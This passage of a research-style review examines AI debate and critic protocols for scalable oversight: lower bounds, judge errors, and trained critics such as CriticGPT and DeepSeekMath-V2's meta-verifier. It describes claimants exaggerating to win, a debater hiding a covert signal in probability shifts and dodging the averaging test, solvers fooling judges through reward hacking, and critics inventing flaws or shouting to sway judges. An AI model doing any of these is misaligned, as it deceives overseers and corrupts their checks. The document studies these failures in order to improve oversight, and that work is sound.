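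A dishonest objector can't increase the number of runs, because that number is fixed before the debate starts. The objector also gains nothing by choosing subclaims that look weak, since an honest claimant can defend them all. However, the claimant must know the correct answer to every subclaim it puts forward, as in prover-estimator debate.

### Whether the objector has to be an AI system

A short computer program could calculate ρ for a majority vote and draw a random number, so it is unclear why the protocol needs a second AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate relies on two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, and they replace the second system with spot checks by the verifier.

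Their main example is a long legal contract, where a person would have to judge whether each passage is correct. They assume that changing up to a fraction ε of the human judgements would not change the overall result. In their most efficient protocol for such tasks, the number of judgements the verifier needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, however long the contract is. That protocol protects only against a dishonest system with limited computing power. Their other protocols also protect against systems with unlimited computing power, but require more judgements if some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

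Li and colleagues describe this kind of robustness as a special case of theirs, in which every judgement has the same weight. Equal weights would not suit the example with one crucial subclaim and 66 interchangeable ones. Chen and colleagues also need a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas a claimant in the October protocol can invent each split when the debate reaches it. The October protocol is therefore more flexible for arguments that a claimant has to develop during the debate, though its objector does little that a program couldn't do.

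### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that random draws are close to the best possible method. Their proof gives a checker every advantage. It can see the whole tree, it has the help of an honest objector, and it can choose each question for the human after seeing the previous answers. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε still has to ask at least

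(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions. With ρ = 4, three splits and a 5 per cent error rate, that is 58 questions. The protocol needs 191, about three times as many.

Suppose there are 50 supporting papers out of 99, and the checker reads ten of the 50. However it chooses them, at least one paper has no more than a 20 per cent chance of being among the ten. If that paper is the wrong one, the checker will miss it at least 80 per cent of the time. The proof for a deeper tree shows that every split has a block the checker is unlikely to hit, so the difficulty multiplies from one split to the next. The theory of combined functions in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013) leads to the same bound, roughly ρᵈ.

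The lower bound is compatible with *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that the judge has to read very little even when the problem is large. Their objector knows where the error is, whereas the lower bound counts questions from the objector and the judge together and so includes the work of finding the error.

The bound depends on two assumptions. Each final claim must correspond to a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many claims at once. Human judgement must also be a black box, meaning that the checker can get a person's answer to a question but can't examine how the person reached it.

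Because the steps of an ordinary computer program can be inspected, a single AI system can prove claims about the program by rewriting it as a polynomial, which the verifier then tests at a random point. A false claim about a polynomial is wrong at almost every point, so one random test usually exposes it. Most of these points don't correspond to any real question, though, so a person can't supply answers for them.

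Chen and colleagues show that if a suitable low-degree polynomial can represent the source of the answers, their verifier needs to query it only once. They suggest that a database such as the web could be converted into this form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgement, because doing so would require something like the code that produces that judgement. They leave open whether an objector could instead beat the bound by exploiting the limits of the claimant's computing power.

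### True claims that lose

A claimant who truthfully says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim loses immediately if the limit is 4. Li and colleagues defend this result by arguing that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on imprecise human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That reasoning is sensible for a review of published research but less convincing for a mathematical proof, where people may be able to check each step with near certainty.

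The claimant can bring a 64-step proof, whose ρ would otherwise be 64, within a limit of 4 by splitting it into four parts, each part into four, and each of those into four again. The protocol then accepts the proof but saves no work, because the debate needs 191 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false step, while a judge who reads all 64 steps is certain to find it.

As Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted of their own protocol, the claimant needs only one robust argument, however many fragile ones exist. But some true claims may have no robust argument. Chen and colleagues suggest adding robustness by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when people misjudge a step, but it doesn't help a proof survive a step that really is false.

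The limit can also reward exaggeration. Suppose exactly 50 papers support the claim, so the claim is true. A claimant that honestly reports 50 loses every run. If it reports 66, 16 of its answers are false, but the argument passes the fragility check. The objector draws one of the 16 false subclaims only 24 per cent of the time, and then has to draw another false one at each of the next two splits. If its chance of doing so is 1 in 4 at each split, the claimant loses one run in 66.

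Over 191 runs, a claimant who made the exaggeration would lose at least once about 95 per cent of the time. In training that rewards each run separately, that claimant would win 98 per cent of runs, while an honest claimant would win none. The theorems don't rule this out, because completeness covers true claims with a robust argument and soundness covers false claims. A true claim with only a fragile argument falls under neither.

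Developers could avoid part of this problem by recording why the claimant lost. A loss at the fragility check shows only that the argument was unsuitable, so they could treat the debate as giving no answer. Buhl and colleagues hoped debate would handle unstable questions this way. But if the claimant simply got no reward for such a debate, it would still do better by exaggerating, unless the penalty for being caught were large enough.

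### When the judge makes mistakes

The protocol's guarantees assume that the human judges every final claim correctly. An honest claimant has to win every run, so even rare mistakes by the judge can make it lose. If the judge wrongly rejects a true final claim 1 per cent of the time, the claimant's chance of winning all 191 runs is 0.99¹⁹¹, or 15 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it is 83 per cent.

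Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study this trade-off for a person who checks the work of a single language model. In one example, a conference schedule supposedly has no clashes. The organiser picks one of its requirements at random, such as a speaker's availability, and checks it against the records. Each further check makes a bad schedule less likely to pass, but gives the organiser another chance to reject a good one by mistake. Tiredness also matters, because the organiser has to spread a fixed amount of effort over more checks.

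Several judges can reduce random mistakes. If three people judge each final claim independently, each with an error rate of 1 per cent, their majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. An honest claimant then wins all 191 runs 94 per cent of the time, but this requires 573 human judgements.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges corrected their answers after debates and weaker AI judges did not, which is a reason for caution about replacing people with a weaker AI model to save money. AI judges might do better in the October protocol because each judge rules on one small claim instead of following a whole debate, but developers would have to test that.

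A bigger penalty for losing could replace some of the repetition. With a perfect judge and a 1-in-64 chance of being caught, a liar loses points on average if a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 64. But if the judge wrongly rejects 2 per cent of true final claims, an honest claimant also loses an average of 0.3 points per run, so the penalty would deter honest claimants from taking part too.

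Repetition and extra judges don't help when people all make the same mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, considers judges who are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, when nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting the objector overturn that fraction of the judge's answers, so that only arguments robust to such errors can win. It is hard to decide which questions the fraction should be measured over. People might be wrong about 1 in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, while a trained claimant steers nearly every debate towards the kind they get wrong.

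In the October protocol, the objector picks subclaims at random, but the claimant writes them. If the claimant can arrange for its false final claims to be ones that people consistently mistake for true, it will win every run. A reader of the UK AISI post asked how to measure the error rate for questions with no known answers. The reply was a suggestion to give teams of experts more time to answer some of them, which would provide a partial check.

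### What else a debate conveys

Even when the judge is accurate and the verdict is honest, the claimant has some freedom over what people learn from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The claimant can prove that the bridge is unsafe using evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge has not been asked about the cause, and nobody in the debate has a reason to dispute it.

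Holland and colleagues analyse the second version of the doubly-efficient protocol, in which the claimant predicts probabilities. Its rules have to tolerate small sampling errors, and a claimant can use this tolerance to signal whether maintenance was to blame, by making every probability slightly too high if it was and slightly too low if it was not.

In the most favourable case for accuracy, shifts of less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, have almost no effect on the claimant's chance of winning. One such shift carries very little information, but the total grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift. Ignoring constant factors, it becomes substantial after several million steps. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and Holland and colleagues don't show that language models behave this way.

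The remedy gives the objector a second ground for objection: that the claimant's recent probabilities have all leaned in the same direction. Checking 256 steps together detects a persistent shift of 1/2,400, and checking 10,000 detects one of 1/15,000. The judge must examine the whole group of steps, so detecting smaller shifts takes more human work. The test averages the errors, so a claimant could evade it by alternating between probabilities that are too high and too low.

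The October protocol closes this channel because the claimant answers yes or no instead of giving probabilities. The claimant still decides how to split each claim and word the parts. In the bridge debate, it could divide "the bridge is unsafe" into subclaims about rusted bolts, missed inspections and overdue repairs, or about load and metal fatigue. If both arguments are true and robust, the claimant wins with either, and the rules give the objector no grounds to challenge the choice.

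## Training AI critics to support their objections

Experiments with trained models have mostly tested a simpler setup than recursive debate, in which one model, the objector, lists the faults in an answer and a person or another model evaluates the list. The recurring problem is that a model rewarded for finding faults also invents them.

### OpenAI's code critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. In each review, it quotes one or more passages of the code and comments on what is wrong with them. Like the human objectors of 2019, it has to identify the step it disputes.

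Training it required programs with known errors, which the team obtained as follows:

1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and describes it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered program, noting whether each one found the bug and whether it invented others, and rates their overall quality.
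4. A second model learns to predict these overall ratings, and CriticGPT learns to write critiques that score well on the prediction.

An invented bug has no fixed price under this scheme. It costs the critic only as much as it lowers the predicted rating.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On errors that ChatGPT made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. In another test, it reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. The other reports were wrong or concerned something less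 serious.

Critiques that made more claims found more real bugs and also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues used this to adjust the critic after training. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a predicted rating of 1.0, and another has four comments and a rating of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one wins 1.5 to 1.4, because the larger bonus gives more weight to the number of objections. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five comments per critique, but didn't know which would be best for training ChatGPT.

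A human check worked better than any of these settings. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted many of them. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs.

### What a false alarm costs

OpenAI later trained a code reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of a comment:

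P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would do 10 units of damage, checking a comment takes effort equivalent to 1 unit, and a false alarm does 4 units of damage. A comment is then worth making when it has more than a 36 per cent chance of being right. If false alarms do no damage, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

The same objection can therefore be worth raising in one setting and not in another. OpenAI puts catching mistakes ahead of avoiding false alarms when the reviewer helps train a model that writes code, but reverses that priority when the reviewer advises engineers, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, since an engineer may change code just to satisfy the reviewer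 or ignore a comment that is correct but unimportant.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the reasons as well as the verdict

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a penalty for invented flaws into training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof, list its flaws and score it 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them.

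At first the verifier's reward depended on how close its score *s′* came to the expert's score *s*:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This checks the verdict but not the reasons. A verifier that gave a bad proof the right score could list flaws that didn't exist and still earn full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. Experts had rated a set of the verifier's reports to show it how. The new reward was

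R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. R_meta is 0 if every reported flaw is false and 0.5 if only some are. A report with no false flaws gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly expressed or its score doesn't match the flaws it lists.

The table shows what several reports would earn if the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

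| Proof | Verifier's report | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal error | The real error, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal error | The real error and an invented one, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fatal error | Only an invented error, score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatal error | No errors, score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | No errors, score 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | An invented minor error, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

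The third report would have earned full marks under the original reward. This verifier earns nothing for a correct verdict based entirely on false reasons, whereas after *Hicks* an employer can win a discrimination suit even if the reasons it gave were false.

The meta-verifier is instructed to judge only the flaws that a report mentions, so it gives the fourth report full marks. Missing a flaw instead lowers the verifier's reward through R_score. The two kinds of error have separate penalties, so the verifier can't earn a good reward by avoiding only one.

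### No limit on objections, but little reason to add one

A report of ten real flaws earns the same reward as a report of one, provided that both give the right score. Suppose the verifier has found a fatal error and suspects a second flaw that is 90 per cent likely to be real. Reporting only the first earns 1, while reporting both earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average, so the verifier does better to leave out the second. This hardly matters for scoring the proof, but someone who wants to repair it would want to know about the suspected flaw.

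The rule works less well when the verifier knows that a proof is wrong but can't find the error, as with an obfuscated argument. Suppose one of ten steps is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Objecting to a single step earns 0.1 on average. If the meta-verifier accepts the explanation given for the real error, objecting to all ten earns 0.5, because one objection is correct and the nine false ones can't lower the rating any further. A penalty for each false objection would remove this incentive. Shao and colleagues don't report that their verifier behaved this way, and this situation may be rare in contest proofs.

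### What the second check achieved

On proofs set aside for testing, the second check raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96. Reports are rated 0, 0.5 or 1, so the share with some fault fell from between 15 and 30 per cent to between 4 and 8 per cent. Shao and colleagues report that the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before, but they give no figure.

The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the verifier was trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from alleged flaws that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. Ratings by experts who had no part in the training would be better evidence.

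Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a reward for the assessment. If the proof scores 0, the model receives 0.24 for describing the errors accurately and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. In a zero-sum debate, by contrast, a claimant who admits a fatal error loses.

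For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
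| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 |

The first two results are good enough for gold medals. They show that the whole system can write sound proofs, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed, because Shao and colleagues don't report results for the same contests without it.

### Critics that are rewarded only for winning

In an ordinary debate, the objector gains by convincing the judge, whether or not its objection is true. Even so, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. They found no such benefit from training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

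Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report a larger problem with false objections. Their team at Google DeepMind trained one model to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise its solutions, with a language model as judge. When the solver trained against the judge alone, it learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose higher and stayed there. The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers.

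The critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its criticism, it fooled the judge so often that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The team had to impose a limit, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge may also exclude some valid criticisms. They accept false objections in principle, because only the solver's first answer matters once training is over. But when a false objection succeeds during training, the solver learns that a correct answer was wrong.

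In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, varied how hard the critic searched for an objection. For each of 28 programming, formal proof and visual puzzle questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged the solutions. The solutions that the judge favoured were more accurate overall when it saw a critique. Showing it the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no clear further difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The judge saw only one critique at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an objector raises more than one objection.

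To save money, the researchers had switched off the models' hidden reasoning, so the critic often raised and withdrew several false objections before it reached a real flaw. By then the judge had become suspicious, and the true objection carried less weight, even though the rules did not penalize false ones.

Long exchanges may add little when the first objection is good. An early version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. These tests didn't involve training. The rewritten version (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that debate outperformed a single adviser only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

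### Objectors that can change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a procedure in which the two sides look for the point on which their disagreement depends. The two sides start with different answers, one of them correct. In the collaborative procedure, either side may adopt the other's answer after each exchange, while in the paper's version of debate neither may concede. On difficult science and general knowledge questions, the judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time with the collaborative procedure and 49.2 per cent with debate. A judge guessing between the two answers would be right about half the time.

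The comparison suggests that forcing a model to maintain an objection it no longer believes makes the judge's task harder. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow instructions and reason reliably, so the comparison doesn't show that collaboration would be safe with dishonest models. When the models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the protocol offers little protection if they agree on something false.

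An objection can also help the models learn what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. It proves that in some cases two opposed debaters can't learn to give correct answers, while two cooperating debaters can after a limited number of mistakes. An objector rewarded only for winning has no incentive to choose the objections whose verdicts would reveal the most about the judge's standards.

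Their other result concerns judges who make errors. For any number *d*, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 10, five wrong verdicts could cause 50 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. These are worst cases in a mathematical model, and real training may be less fragile.

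### When nobody can check the checker

All these critics object to a complete answer, whereas an objector in recursive debate has to steer a dispute through several levels of subclaims. Guan and Hou's unsuccessful test of prover-estimator debate appears to be the only published attempt to train models to do this. Arcadia Alignment lists protocols that split problems into subclaims as future work. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of objections, or the penalty for failed ones, while training models in recursive debate.

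Most of the successes also depend on errors that somebody can confirm. CriticGPT's trainers knew where the inserted bugs were. When they compared critiques of ordinary faulty code where no bug had been identified beforehand, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on hard programming contest problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair and couldn't run either one. The critic gave them no significant help. The team did not study bugs spread across many lines, the closest equivalent in code to a flaw that is hard to locate.

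On open questions, such as whether a research plan is worth funding, experts may disagree about whether an alleged flaw is a flaw. A meta-verifier trained on their ratings would learn which objections sound reasonable to them.

The second check can fail even in mathematics. DeepSeek replaced the human experts with an automatic procedure for its last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and a reported flaw counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed flaw counted as correct, and the team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

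Repeated checks catch flaws that the model detects only some of the time. If each of 64 independent checks has a 5 per cent chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But the same model performs every check, so if it never detects a certain kind of error, all the checks will miss it. The automatic procedure would then label the faulty proof as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept it.
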